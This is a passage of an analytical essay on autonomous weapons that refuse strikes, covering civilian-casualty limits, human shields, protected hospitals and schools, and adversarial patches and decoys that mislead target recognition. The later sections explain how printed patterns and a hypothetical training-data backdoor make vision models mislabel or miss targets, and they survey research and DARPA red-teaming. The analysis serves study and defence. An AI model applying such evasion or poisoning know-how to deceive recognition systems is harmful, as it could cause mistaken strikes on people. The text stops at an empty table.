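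In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the limit was 30 civilian casualties per strike. The military later called such limits non-combatant casualty cut-off values. A commander who expected a strike to exceed the value had to ask a higher authority for approval, in some cases the defence secretary or the president. The values varied with the target. Gersten said the value would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander, as it was for most targets during much of the Obama administration.

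Asking for an exception could be a formality. Gersten helped run the air campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and 2016, and sometimes needed permission for a strike with a value of 15. He said his superior agreed "100 times out of 100". The Pentagon dropped the values in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful.

Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the limits on expected civilian deaths. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, saw strong evidence that lower limits had reduced civilian harm. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 war, said the military never compared its predicted deaths with the actual ones, and that his own predictions had relied on old census figures. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected that the zero limit used against Islamic State gave the group more time to commit atrocities. He argued that if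 expected civilian deaths always made a strike illegal, enemies would surround themselves with civilians, as he said many already did.

Israel also set a numerical limit. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians each. The Israeli military acknowledged that it had changed its rules but said its forces had followed the law. No enemy is known to have responded to this limit or the American one by gathering just enough people to exceed it. But both limits became public, and one built into thousands of weapons would be harder to keep secret than one held at a headquarters.

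### What an enemy gains by learning the limit

Suppose a loitering munition refuses any strike that it estimates would kill more than 10 civilians, and it estimates that a strike on a house would kill half the people inside. (These figures are invented.) It would attack a house with 20 civilians inside but refuse if there were 21. An enemy who knows this can protect a launcher with 21 civilians, whether the launcher is out of rockets or about to fire on a barracks. The law would treat those two cases differently because it weighs civilian harm against military advantage. An enemy might not need real people if it could make them appear in phone data, which a later section covers.

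Keeping N secret makes shielding less reliable, but it could put more civilians in danger. If the enemy thinks that 5, 10, 15 and 20 are equally likely limits, holding 21 people gives it only a 50 per cent chance of protection. To be certain, it needs 41, and a force that can round up families at gunpoint may round up more. Each strike and each refusal would also help the enemy work out N by narrowing the range of possible limits.

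Human review makes the response less predictable. To see how much that helps, let V be the launcher's value to the enemy, a₀ the probability of a strike without shields, and a₁ the probability with them. If the strike kills the shields, the enemy gains G from the public outcry. Moving the civilians costs it K. Its net gain from shielding is

(a₀ − a₁) × V + a₁ × G − K

The table uses V = 10, G = 3, K = 1 and a₀ = 0.9.

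| How the attacker responds to shields | Probability of a strike (a₁) | Enemy's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon nearly always refuses | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| A person reviews each case | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| The attacker ignores the shields | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Review reduces the incentive to use shields but doesn't remove it. Even if the attacker ignores the shields, the enemy makes a small gain, all from the outcry. This is a problem for *Chink in the Armor*, which uses behavioural science to argue that combatants will give up shielding only if it never stops an attack. If G were 1 instead of 3, shielding would no longer benefit the enemy when the attacker ignores it, so the argument could work against an enemy who gains little from dead civilians. If Scrocca was right, Islamic State gained a good deal from them. Ignoring shields would also kill the people the policy is meant to protect in the long run,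 and Article 51(8) forbids it whenever the expected harm is excessive.

A better response is to attack in a way that endangers fewer people. Human Rights Watch (2017) urged Iraqi and coalition forces in western Mosul to take the presence of shields into account when choosing weapons. When Iraqi forces placed missile launchers next to mosques, Deptula had his aircraft carry 500-pound bombs filled with concrete instead of explosive. If such a weapon were expected to kill only a tenth of the people nearby, an enemy would need to have more than 100 civilians near the target to exceed a limit of 10 expected deaths.

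Such weapons are not always available, and the estimate can be badly wrong, as it was in al-Jadida. GCSP's *Addressing the use of human shield* notes that an attacker who holds back may have to make additional efforts against the target and expose its troops to greater risk. The Iraqi soldiers who stopped firing in March 2017 and reached the house a day later presumably accepted some of that risk. A system that refuses would be more useful, and harder for an enemy to predict, if it proposed alternatives like these.

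### Uruzgan, 2010: a claim of shielding with almost no evidence

Forces that have killed civilians often claim that the enemy was using them as shields. Van Schaack (2017), in *Human Shields*, describes how supporters of Sri Lanka's government defended its unlawful attacks by pointing to the Tamil Tigers' real and "despicable" manipulation of civilians. *What we talk about when we talk about human shields* warns that if a force can treat nearly everyone in an area as targetable, "civilian" becomes an empty category. It gives Gaza since October 2023 as an extreme example.

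An American strike in Afghanistan shows how such a claim can arise before anyone has died. Early on 21 February 2010, a Predator drone crew was following vehicles in Uruzgan province that it believed were carrying Taliban fighters towards American and Afghan troops. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs what the crew said, using the US military's investigation.

Analysts watching the same video in Florida reported one child and then two. The crew doubted them, and the pilot told the troops on the ground that there were two "possible" children. Minutes later the crew thought they saw a scuffle in the back of a truck. Without consulting the analysts, the pilot reported the "potential use of human shields", and the ground commander called for more air support. American helicopters later destroyed the vehicles. Counts of the dead, all civilians, ranged from 15 to 23.

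The crew had almost no evidence of shielding, but the idea allowed them to see signs of civilians and still believe the vehicles were hostile. They no longer took a child in the truck as a sign of a family on a journey. One crew member also thought that if the people in the vehicles opened fire, this would essentially put "any possible civilian casualties on the enemy". But under Article 51(8), the attacker would still have owed those civilians precautions and a judgement about proportionality.

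Software could make the same mistake faster. If it had a category for human shields and gave them less weight than other civilians, one doubtful report of a scuffle would lower its estimate of the harm from a strike and make a refusal less likely. It should count the two children in full even if there are signs of shielding. Evidence that the enemy put them there belongs in a separate record, which prosecutors may need later.

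## Military use of hospitals, schools and ancient sites

A hospital, school or ancient temple can lose its legal protection if fighters use it for military purposes, unlike people held as human shields, who remain civilians whatever their captors do with them. The law may then allow an attack on the building, and software that refuses because of the kind of building it detects would be making a false refusal. The conditions differ for each kind of site, and a camera cannot show whether most of them are met.

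### How a hospital loses its protection

The First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects the medical units of armed forces, and the Fourth protects civilian hospitals. Article 13 of Additional Protocol I applies nearly the same rule to civilian medical units in general. Before a force may attack a hospital, all of these conditions must hold:

1. Somebody is using the hospital, outside its humanitarian duties, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. The usual examples are sheltering able-bodied fighters, storing ammunition and running an observation post. Treating wounded fighters does not count, and neither does keeping small arms taken from them. Article 13 also lets staff carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients.
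2. The attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate.
3. The people misusing the hospital have ignored the warning.
4. The part under attack is a military objective. It must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action, and destroying or capturing it must offer a definite advantage at the time.
5. The attack also meets the ordinary rules on proportionality and precautions.

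The time limit can be zero in an emergency. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual accepts that troops under heavy fire from a hospital may shoot back without giving a warning first.

A drone might film a man with a rifle at a hospital door, but the image would not show whether he was a guard, which the law permits, or a fighter using the building as a base. The warning required before an attack passes between people, so the software has no record of it unless someone enters it.

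Schools and cultural property follow different rules. The table uses the 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property and its Second Protocol of 1999.

| | What ends the protection | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital** | Acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian duties | Required, and the enemy must have ignored it |
| **School** | Becoming a military objective, for example as a barracks | Only the general duty to warn civilians when circumstances permit |
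| **Cultural property, 1954** | Military necessity that "imperatively" requires an attack | None specified |
| **Cultural property, 1999** | Becoming a military objective by its function, if no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage | Required when circumstances permit |

Legally, a school is an ordinary civilian object, without the special protection that hospitals have. The 1999 protocol restricts who may decide to attack cultural property, normally to the commander of a battalion or larger force. For sites on a special international list, the highest operational level of command must usually make the decision. A loitering munition could not meet that requirement by itself. The United States joined the 1954 convention in 2009 but is not a party to the 1999 protocol, and neither is Israel.

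### No-strike lists

Armies keep lists of places they must not attack. For the 1991 Gulf War, US Central Command compiled one that included historical, archaeological and religious sites in Iraq and Kuwait. Its analysts also searched within six miles of each main target for schools, hospitals and mosques. The modern American No Strike List covers places protected by law, along with some that commanders want to spare for political reasons. If an enemy starts using a listed place for military purposes, commanders can remove it.

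Checking a list of protected sites takes almost no time, works through cloud and at night, and does not depend on markings that an enemy can paint on a roof. But a list will not show that fighters have moved into a hospital since its last update, and it does not protect a school that nobody added to it. Weapons crews also need to have the list and use it. A later section covers attacks on sites whose coordinates had been reported.

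### Ur, 1991

During the Gulf War, Iraq parked two fighter aircraft beside the temple at Ur, whose stepped tower is about 4,000 years old. The Pentagon's final report to Congress, *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992), explained that Iraq expected the coalition's respect for cultural property to protect the aircraft.

The Pentagon believed that the law allowed an attack and that Iraq would be responsible for any damage to the temple. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the head of Central Command, decided against it out of respect for cultural property and because the aircraft had no runway or servicing equipment nearby. Iraq had in effect put them out of action itself, so destroying them would have gained little compared with the risk to the temple.

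The legal claim holds for the aircraft, which were military objectives wherever they stood. But parking them there did not make the temple a military objective. Damage to the temple would have counted as incidental harm, which the coalition still had a duty to limit.

A system able to refuse could have identified the temple from a list and the aircraft from camera images, but it would also have needed to work out that the aircraft could not fly. Overhead images might have shown that there was no runway, but someone would have had to program the software to look for one and to give the target a lower value if it was missing.

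Suppose, using invented figures, that leaving two stranded aircraft intact does 1 unit of harm and wrongly wrecking the temple does 50. The refusal threshold is then 1/51, or about 2 per cent, so even slight doubt about the strike's legality would justify refusing. If the aircraft could have taken off that night to bomb coalition troops, a refusal might do 25 units of harm, raising the threshold to 25/75, or about 33 per cent. The temple's entry on a no-strike list would be the same in both cases.

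If the Pentagon was right about the law, software that declined the strike as unlawful would have made a provoked refusal, though the coalition would have lost almost no military advantage. Schwarzkopf could reject the attack without thinking it illegal. The coalition also kept other cultural sites on its no-strike list, even where Iraq had placed valuable equipment in or near them, and some of those decisions may have given up more military advantage.

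### Al-Shifa hospital, November 2023

Al-Shifa, in Gaza City, was the largest hospital in Gaza. On 27 October 2023, three weeks into the war, the Israeli military's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said that Hamas had its main headquarters in and under the hospital. He presented a map and an animation of underground rooms that fighters could supposedly reach from the wards. Hamas and the hospital's staff denied the claim.

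The US government supported part of the claim. On 14 November John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said American intelligence showed that Hamas and another armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, were running a command post from Al-Shifa and had stored weapons there. He also said the United States did not support striking a hospital from the air and did not want a firefight inside one.

Israeli troops entered the next morning. Israel said it had told officials in Gaza the day before that military activity in the hospital had to stop within 12 hours. The troops displayed rifles, grenades and other equipment that they said they had found there, some of it behind a scanner. They later showed a tunnel about 55 metres long that led to a blast-proof door with a few rooms behind it. Israel also released security footage of Hamas fighters bringing two hostages into the hospital on 7 October.

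Independent assessments gave different answers, partly because they addressed different claims:

- The Washington Post reported in December 2023 that the rooms off the tunnel showed no immediate sign of military use. It found no evidence that anyone could reach the tunnels from the wards, and none that the five buildings Hagari had singled out were connected to them.
- US intelligence agencies, in an assessment partly declassified in January 2024, were confident that the two groups had used the complex for some command activities, to store some weapons and to hold at least a few hostages. They also concluded that Hamas had left days before the raid.
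- The New York Times reviewed classified Israeli documents in February 2024 and concluded that Hamas had stored weapons at the hospital and used it for cover. It put the tunnel at more than 200 metres, but wrote that Israel had struggled to prove that there was a command centre.
- The UN human rights office, in a report on Gaza's hospitals published at the end of 2024, found that Israel had not made enough information public to substantiate its claims of military use.

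The evidence that Hamas made some military use of the complex is fairly strong, though much of it comes from governments that did not publish their sources. The evidence that the complex housed a main headquarters is weak. The difference matters most for proportionality, because capturing a headquarters would justify more risk to patients than capturing a few rifles and an empty tunnel. Rifles alone would be weak evidence of military use, since a hospital may hold weapons taken from the wounded.

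By the UN's count, at least 40 patients, including four premature babies, died at Al-Shifa in the days before the raid, as fighting surrounded the hospital and its power failed. A World Health Organization team found 291 patients still there on 18 November.

To decide whether to refuse the operation at Al-Shifa, the software would have depended on secret intelligence about who was using the tunnels. It would also have needed information on how recent that intelligence was, whether anyone had acted on the warning, and how many patients could not leave. All of this would have come from the force that wanted to carry out the operation. The list would have confirmed only that Al-Shifa was a hospital, which nobody disputed, and an overhead camera could not have shown the tunnels.

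It would also have needed to know what kind of operation it was judging. Bombing the complex, searching it on foot and cutting off its surroundings put patients at different risks. Refusing to bomb the hospital would not have stopped troops from entering it or restored its electricity. Refusing the whole operation could have left weapons, a tunnel and possibly hostages in enemy hands. But if the American assessment was right and Hamas had already gone, waiting for better intelligence would have given up much less than commanders expected.

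### The school in Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, but there has been no final count, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The attack did not involve a provoked refusal, and no safeguard stopped it.

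The school stood next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base and had once been on the same site. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that builders had added separate entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

Yuan (2026), writing for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, relays a CNN report on how the mistake happened. According to CNN's sources, Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets quickly, so analysts first updated their information on mobile threats such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many records for fixed, lower-priority targets were still old, some dating back a decade. Senior commanders disregarded warnings in two American target databases that the Iranian records needed updating before use. A satellite image from December 2025 had shown people apparently playing in the school's yard.

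In September a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission found no evidence of military use of the school. The Americans had relied on insufficiently checked intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Gulf News reports that the mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base.

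These accounts can fit together if an old record still treated the school as part of the base. But they differ on how important the target was, since a senior commander's location would hardly be a low priority. The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the council that the mission had no access to Iran and that its findings captured only part of what had happened (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026).

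A war crime charge depends on the attackers' state of mind. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's view that the United States acted "wilfully", meaning recklessly. Some international courts have accepted recklessness as enough for crimes of this kind, but the International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

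AI's role is much less clear than that of old intelligence. O'Connor reports that the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform built by Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blamed the school strike on over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's Dario Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision.

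An outdated record could have caused the same strike without any AI. The more plausible charge is that software let the force approve targets faster than people could check them. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up the error. The Pentagon has not released its records, which might show whether that happened at Minab.

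A preliminary American assessment put the United States at fault, according to The Public's Radio. In July, a CNN report carried in Egypt Independent, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), said that the inquiry had been with a military command for months while leaders held off ordering a standard review of the intelligence. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month, Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections. More than three weeks after the vote, O'Connor wrote that they were still unpublished.

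Software could have refused this strike if it had known only that the building was a school, without judging proportionality or detecting a hidden tunnel. A no-strike list could have provided that information, but only if someone had entered the school separately from the base. Even without a list, recent satellite images could have indicated that the building might be a school. Software might have misread those images, however, since many leading models marked this same school as a target in Vals AI's tests. A camera on the missile would have been less useful than satellite images, because the software would have had only seconds to examine a building with no protective emblem.

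An even simpler check would have used only the age of the record. The databases apparently did this already, but commanders could ignore the resulting warning. The warning also seems to have applied to many targets at once, which made it easy to treat as routine, much like the nuisance alarms at Guam. A system that refused any fixed target with an old record would have delayed all of those strikes until somebody looked at a new image.

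The force might have had time to check old records against recent images. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of the first day's 1,000 targets had old records and that each check took 15 minutes. The checks would have taken 50 hours of work, or two hours for 25 analysts. Most of the refusals would probably have been false, because most of the targets would have turned out to be military after all, and they would have delayed strikes on buildings that could not move. The delay would have mattered more if a commander really had been at one of the sites and left in the meantime. The force went ahead without finding out whether one was there, and more than 150 people died.

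### When a rule against striking hospitals can be lifted

A rule against ever striking hospitals is easy to program, and the only mistakes it can cause at hospitals the system recognises are false refusals. A rule that lets any officer lift the protection by reporting military use causes few false refusals, but it allows an attack whenever the report is wrong.

The invented figures below cover 100 proposed strikes on hospitals, 10 of which would be lawful. Officers report military use in all 10 lawful cases and in 30 of the 90 unlawful ones. In those 30, either the report is wrong or the strike doesn't meet the other legal conditions.

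| Rule | False refusals (of 10 lawful strikes) | False compliance (of 90 unlawful strikes) |
|---|---|---|
| Never strike a hospital | 10 | 0 |
| Lift the protection on any report of military use | 0 | 30 |
| Lift it only after checking all five conditions | 3 | 3 |

The fixed rule against striking hospitals looks good because lawful strikes on them are rare. Wrongly bombing a hospital is also usually worse than wrongly sparing one, so many people would accept 10 false refusals to prevent 30 unlawful attacks, or even to prevent only three. But an enemy who learns the rule can cause more false refusals by moving weapons and headquarters into hospitals, just as it could exploit a known limit on civilian deaths. Patients would then be living beside more military targets, and would be protected only while the attacker kept the rule.

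A fixed rule is easier to defend if it applies only to certain weapons. Kirby's position on Al-Shifa was close to this, since he opposed air strikes on hospitals but did not rule out every operation there. A munition could always refuse to hit a recognised hospital, and commanders could still consider a search on foot or a cordon. Either would put soldiers in more danger, and patients can still die when nobody bombs their ward, as they did at Al-Shifa.

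If the rule protecting these sites were easy to lift, attackers would have a reason to make vague accusations. According to the Post's analysis, Hegseth alleged at a briefing days after the Minab strike that schools in Iran were being used to launch attacks, but the UN mission found no evidence of this at the school the Americans hit. A general claim about Iranian schools should not remove any particular school's protection.

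A force could require an officer who wants to lift a hospital's protection to name the building and the harmful act, attach dated evidence, record the warning and the response, and estimate how many patients remain. A system could refuse if any of these were missing. It could not detect a false entry, but investigators would know who had made it.

The permission should also expire, because a building can lawfully be attacked only if it is a military objective at the time. If permissions lasted 48 hours, for example, the intelligence behind Hagari's announcement of 27 October would not have been enough for a raid on 15 November. Somebody would have had to look for recent evidence that Hamas was still there, and might have discovered that it had left.

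## Decoys and printed patterns that mislead target recognition

An army can mislead target recognition without copying a protected sign or endangering civilians. Ukraine has done this with replicas of its most valuable weapons. Russian drones filmed wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher and sent their locations to ships in the Black Sea. The copies drew at least 10 Russian cruise missiles in their first few weeks in the field, according to a senior Ukrainian official quoted in a Washington Post report republished by the Press Herald.

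Ukraine also uses decoy Patriot air defence systems. Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, but Ukraine had received only seven by October. Two American air defence officers, writing for the Modern War Institute, attribute the discrepancy to decoys. Armies also exaggerate their successes for other reasons, so the claims are only rough evidence that the decoys work. The officers explain that a decoy doesn't have to be perfect, because reconnaissance drones often send back poor video. By the time anyone notices the mistake, the real unit has fired or moved.

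Those replicas mainly deceived people, but Russia's tyres seem to have been meant to deceive software. In autumn 2023 Russia began laying tyres on the wings and bodies of bombers at Engels air base. Ukraine was then starting to use missiles that compare an infrared image of the target with stored images. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on a plane's wings make it hard for "a lot of computer vision models" to recognise the plane. Moore was talking about vision models in general and did not mention any missile that had missed, but The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats the remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose.

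On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked several Russian air bases, and video showed tyres on some of the aircraft. Satellite photographs showed seven destroyed bombers at one base, according to an Associated Press report in This Is Tucson. The attack was not a clean test of whether tyres mislead target recognition, because human operators and AI flew the drones jointly and a person could ignore the tyres. Ukraine had also reportedly trained the AI on old Russian aircraft in museums, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025).

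### How a meaningless pattern can change the result

Developers train a modern recogniser on many labelled pictures rather than giving it a written description of a tank. The model learns whatever features separate the tanks from everything else in those pictures. These may include tracks and a gun barrel, but also textures or backgrounds that no person would use. Kwik remarks that such a model might cope with the heaviest snowstorm and then fail because of a random bumper sticker.

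The simplest possible recogniser shows why. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, x, by a learned weight, w, and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If s is above a cut-off, the label is "tank". Now suppose that every pixel changes by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that lowers s. The score falls by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 100,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.001 and a change of 0.01 in each pixel, the score falls by 1. That could be enough to change the label, although a person might not see any difference. Real models are much more complicated, but many small changes can add up in them too.

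An adversarial input is an object, image, text or signal designed to cause an AI model to make mistakes. Attacks on physical objects normally use a bold printed pattern, called a patch, because a distant camera would not pick up very faint changes. A patch on a vehicle is meaningless to people who see it, but it may affect the model's output more than the rest of the vehicle does.

### What an enemy might want the software to get wrong

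Kwik classifies these attacks by the error the enemy wants. The table gives his terms in plainer words.

| Aim | Example | Effect on the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Make the target invisible | A uniform that software does not detect as a soldier | It finds nothing to attack |
| Give the target a protected label | A soldier whom software labels "civilian" or "Red Cross" | It holds fire for a legal reason |
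| Make the AI hit the wrong thing | A banner that draws fire onto an ordinary building | It wastes ammunition, or kills civilians or its own side |
| Lower accuracy in general | Anything that causes frequent errors | Its owner may withdraw it |

A protected label is harder to achieve than invisibility, because an enemy who wants to hide a tank succeeds with any output except "tank". An enemy who wants the label "civilian" needs that exact output. In symbols,

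P(label is "civilian") ≤ P(label is not "tank")

and the gap may be large, since a confused model could answer "tree", "shed" or nothing at all. The enemy usually can't see the output either, so it may never learn which of these it achieved.

A pattern that hides a target from recognition software does not strictly provoke a refusal, because the software never detects a target. The distinction matters less for a system like Arkin's ethical governor, which allows an attack only when the target's identification is sufficiently certain. An enemy can make such a system refuse by lowering that certainty, which is easier than getting it to label the target "civilian".

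The enemy could also leave its soldiers alone and make the software detect dozens of imaginary civilians around them, so that a strike seems disproportionate. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not human shielding, because it puts no real civilians in danger. (Whether false labels can be perfidy is a separate dispute, described earlier.)

Making a weapon hit the wrong target raises a different legal problem. Kwik compares it to false British intelligence reports in the Second World War, which led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. If a pattern could foreseeably cause violence, he would give its maker an attacker's legal duties, including the duty to weigh civilian harm. The weapon's owner would still have to watch for signs of tampering.

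Lowering accuracy is the least precise of the four aims and the easiest to achieve, because any error will do. The purpose is to undermine the owner's trust in the system. Because of the cry-wolf effect, a commander who sees a drone label a tractor as a tank, then a tank as a haystack, may ground the whole fleet even if most of its results are right. Moore described a slower version of the same problem. If retraining a model to recognise planes under tyres takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day, and the force spends a great deal of time on computer vision "with very little to gain".

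An enemy that can tamper with the training data can much more easily make a system assign a specific label. Kwik gives the example of a system secretly trained to treat anyone in sunglasses as a civilian. It would pass ordinary tests, and the enemy would only have to give its fighters sunglasses to exploit it. Tampering would require some access during development, but perhaps not much, since the Pentagon has used online gig workers to label images for a drone project.

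### The turtle and the stop signs

In 2017 researchers at MIT 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that made Google's image classifier label it a rifle. According to Kwik, the classifier kept that label, with about 90 per cent certainty, when they turned the turtle around. Earlier tricks had often stopped working as soon as the camera moved.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car.

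However, a classifier only labels a picture already cropped around an object, while a weapon searching a landscape needs a detector, which must also find each object. In *Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested two common detectors on an early version of the altered signs, and both still detected stop signs.

The qualifier "currently" mattered, because within about a year Song, Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, had designed new patterns that fooled a detector called YOLOv2. Indoors, it missed the sign in over 85 per cent of frames. Outdoors, it missed a sign covered by a full poster in 72.5 per cent of frames and one with stickers in 63.5 per cent. The main result was hiding the sign, which is a weaker effect than making the detector identify it as something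 else.

### Patterns on real cars, filmed from above

The public tests most similar to a drone attack use cars as targets. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares patterns pasted into aerial images with printed ones filmed outdoors, from about 40 metres up a building and from a drone at about 60 metres. Woo and Lee put the patterns either on the car's roof or on the ground around it, and measured how much the detector's confidence that an object was present fell.

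| Pattern | Fall in confidence, pasted into images (%) | Fall in confidence, outdoors on a side street (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Designed, on the roof | 72.6 | 66–80 |
| Designed, around the car | 85.5 | 25–57 |
| Random, on the roof | 29.1 | Not reported |
| Random, around the car | 20.7 | Not reported |

Patterns around the car did best in the digital test but much worse outdoors, where roof patterns lost little of their effect and did better. Roof patterns were less consistent in a car park, where confidence fell by 25 to 79 per cent depending on the car and the light.

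Suppose a weapon identifies a target without a pattern at 90 per cent confidence and may fire only above 60 per cent. If its confidence fell in the same proportions as on the side street, the roof patterns would reduce it to between 18 and 31 per cent, and the weapon would not fire. The patterns around the car would reduce it to between 39 and 67 per cent, so the weapon would sometimes fire.

Woo and Lee give the random patterns too little attention. Another measure, of how well the detector finds cars overall, fell from 56.2 to 20.0 per cent with a random pattern on the roof and to 6.0 per cent with a designed one. Most of the drop therefore came from covering part of the car with something unfamiliar. This makes the tyres seem more plausible as a defence, since they could work the same way without anyone studying the missile's software.

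The test conditions favored the attackers, who knew the detector's internal parameters and were attacking YOLOv3, a model from 2018. Woo and Lee also credit the outdoor table to an earlier publication, so the recordings may be older than the paper. Nobody tried to make the detector label a car as something else.

Other recent "physical" tests are further from a battlefield. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100 per cent success rate, but on a few images of model vehicles 18 centimetres long. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24-scale model cars for its real-world tests. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), which is about military camouflage, states that it does not claim to hide anyone physically.

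### Forcing a particular label in the real world

The best evidence that printed patterns can make a classifier give a chosen wrong label comes from everyday objects. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each about 300 times from different positions. The classifier gave the wrong label that the patch was designed to produce in 45 per cent of the photographs.

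Success depended heavily on the camera's position. Within a metre and nearly head-on, the patches worked 63 per cent of the time, but from a steep angle at the same distance they worked only 0.2 per cent of the time. A standard simulation of the same steep views predicted 60 per cent. Beyond three metres, success fell to between 20 and 25 per cent. A bigger patch should work from farther away, so these distances don't translate directly to a drone over a tank. The results still support Galliott and Scholz's doubts about altered markings.

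Yuan and Zhang also reconstructed 59 other scenes on a computer and varied the camera position. Patches that forced a chosen label quickly stopped working as the view changed, while patches that only hid the object or prevented it from being labeled correctly worked over a wider range. This result is expected from the inequality above, but it does not by itself show how quickly a forced label would fail on a vehicle.

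### Heat cameras, filters and human checks

Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, designed patterns that deceive detectors combining an ordinary camera with a heat-detecting one. They tested the patterns in detailed simulations of several scenes and conditions, but how well such patterns would work outdoors is still an open question. The second sensor should still make the attack harder, because a pattern that misleads an ordinary camera may not show up on one that detects heat.

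Developers can also add software that looks for patches and removes them. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 such defences on 94,000 images in which patterns hid people from detectors. Without a defence, the detectors averaged about 31 out of 100 on a standard accuracy score. The best defence raised that to about 77. One of the next-best defences took around 30 seconds per image, which would be too slow for a munition in its final dive.

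These gains are real, but Zheng and colleagues found that attackers could get past many of the defences by designing patterns to counter them. An enemy that captured a drone could study its defences to do the same. In a small physical test, the patterns became less effective as the camera moved back to nine metres, even with no defence.

A person looking at the image would usually still recognize the tank, so the philosopher David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum, recommends human oversight. He notes, however, that surveillance software may sort far more images than people can look at, and that a sensor that does its own processing may not keep the original picture. Danks also warns against assuming that the effort these attacks require will prevent them. A driver can assume that nobody has spent months designing a sticker for the next stop sign, but armies send autonomous systems into places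 the enemy controls.

### What DARPA has tested

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran an earlier programme called GARD to develop defences against many kinds of attack at once. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists the public test tools that came out of it. DARPA's Matt Turek told DefenseScoop (2024) that a purpose-made sticker might make a model misclassify a tank "as a school bus", but he did not report a test in which this had happened.

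DARPA's newer programme, SABER, responds to the lack of such tests. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have usually tried these attacks in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, and nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. The agency calls the risks to fielded systems "largely unknown".

SABER is building a team to attack the military's own AI. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan to spend nine months on self-driving ground vehicles, then repeat the exercises with drones. The team must consider several sensors together, and DARPA wants to vary how much the attackers know about the system, which would address a large weakness in the academic tests. The team will also examine parts of the system beyond the recognition model, such as sensors and data links. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help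 defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract in February. The exercise results do not appear to be public.

### Could a weapon mistake a tank for a school bus?

Public evidence suggests that an enemy who knows the recognition software can probably make a vehicle harder to detect from the air, at least some of the time. Researchers have also made recognition software give small objects a particular wrong label at close range. No public test has examined whether an attacker who doesn't know a moving weapon's software can make it label a real military vehicle as civilian, though militaries may have run such tests in secret. An enemy could also use conventional disguise to make a tank look like a lorry, which would fool people as well.

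Even an unreliable pattern could stop a weapon that aborts too easily. Suppose, with invented figures, that a munition examines 20 video frames on its way down, and a pattern has a 20 per cent chance of producing the label "civilian" in each frame. For comparison, suppose that smoke and a bad angle leave a real red cross with a 30 per cent chance of being legible in each frame. The table treats the frames as independent.

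| What is on the target | Chance of aborting if one frame is enough (%) | Chance of aborting if more than half must agree (%) |
|---|---|---|
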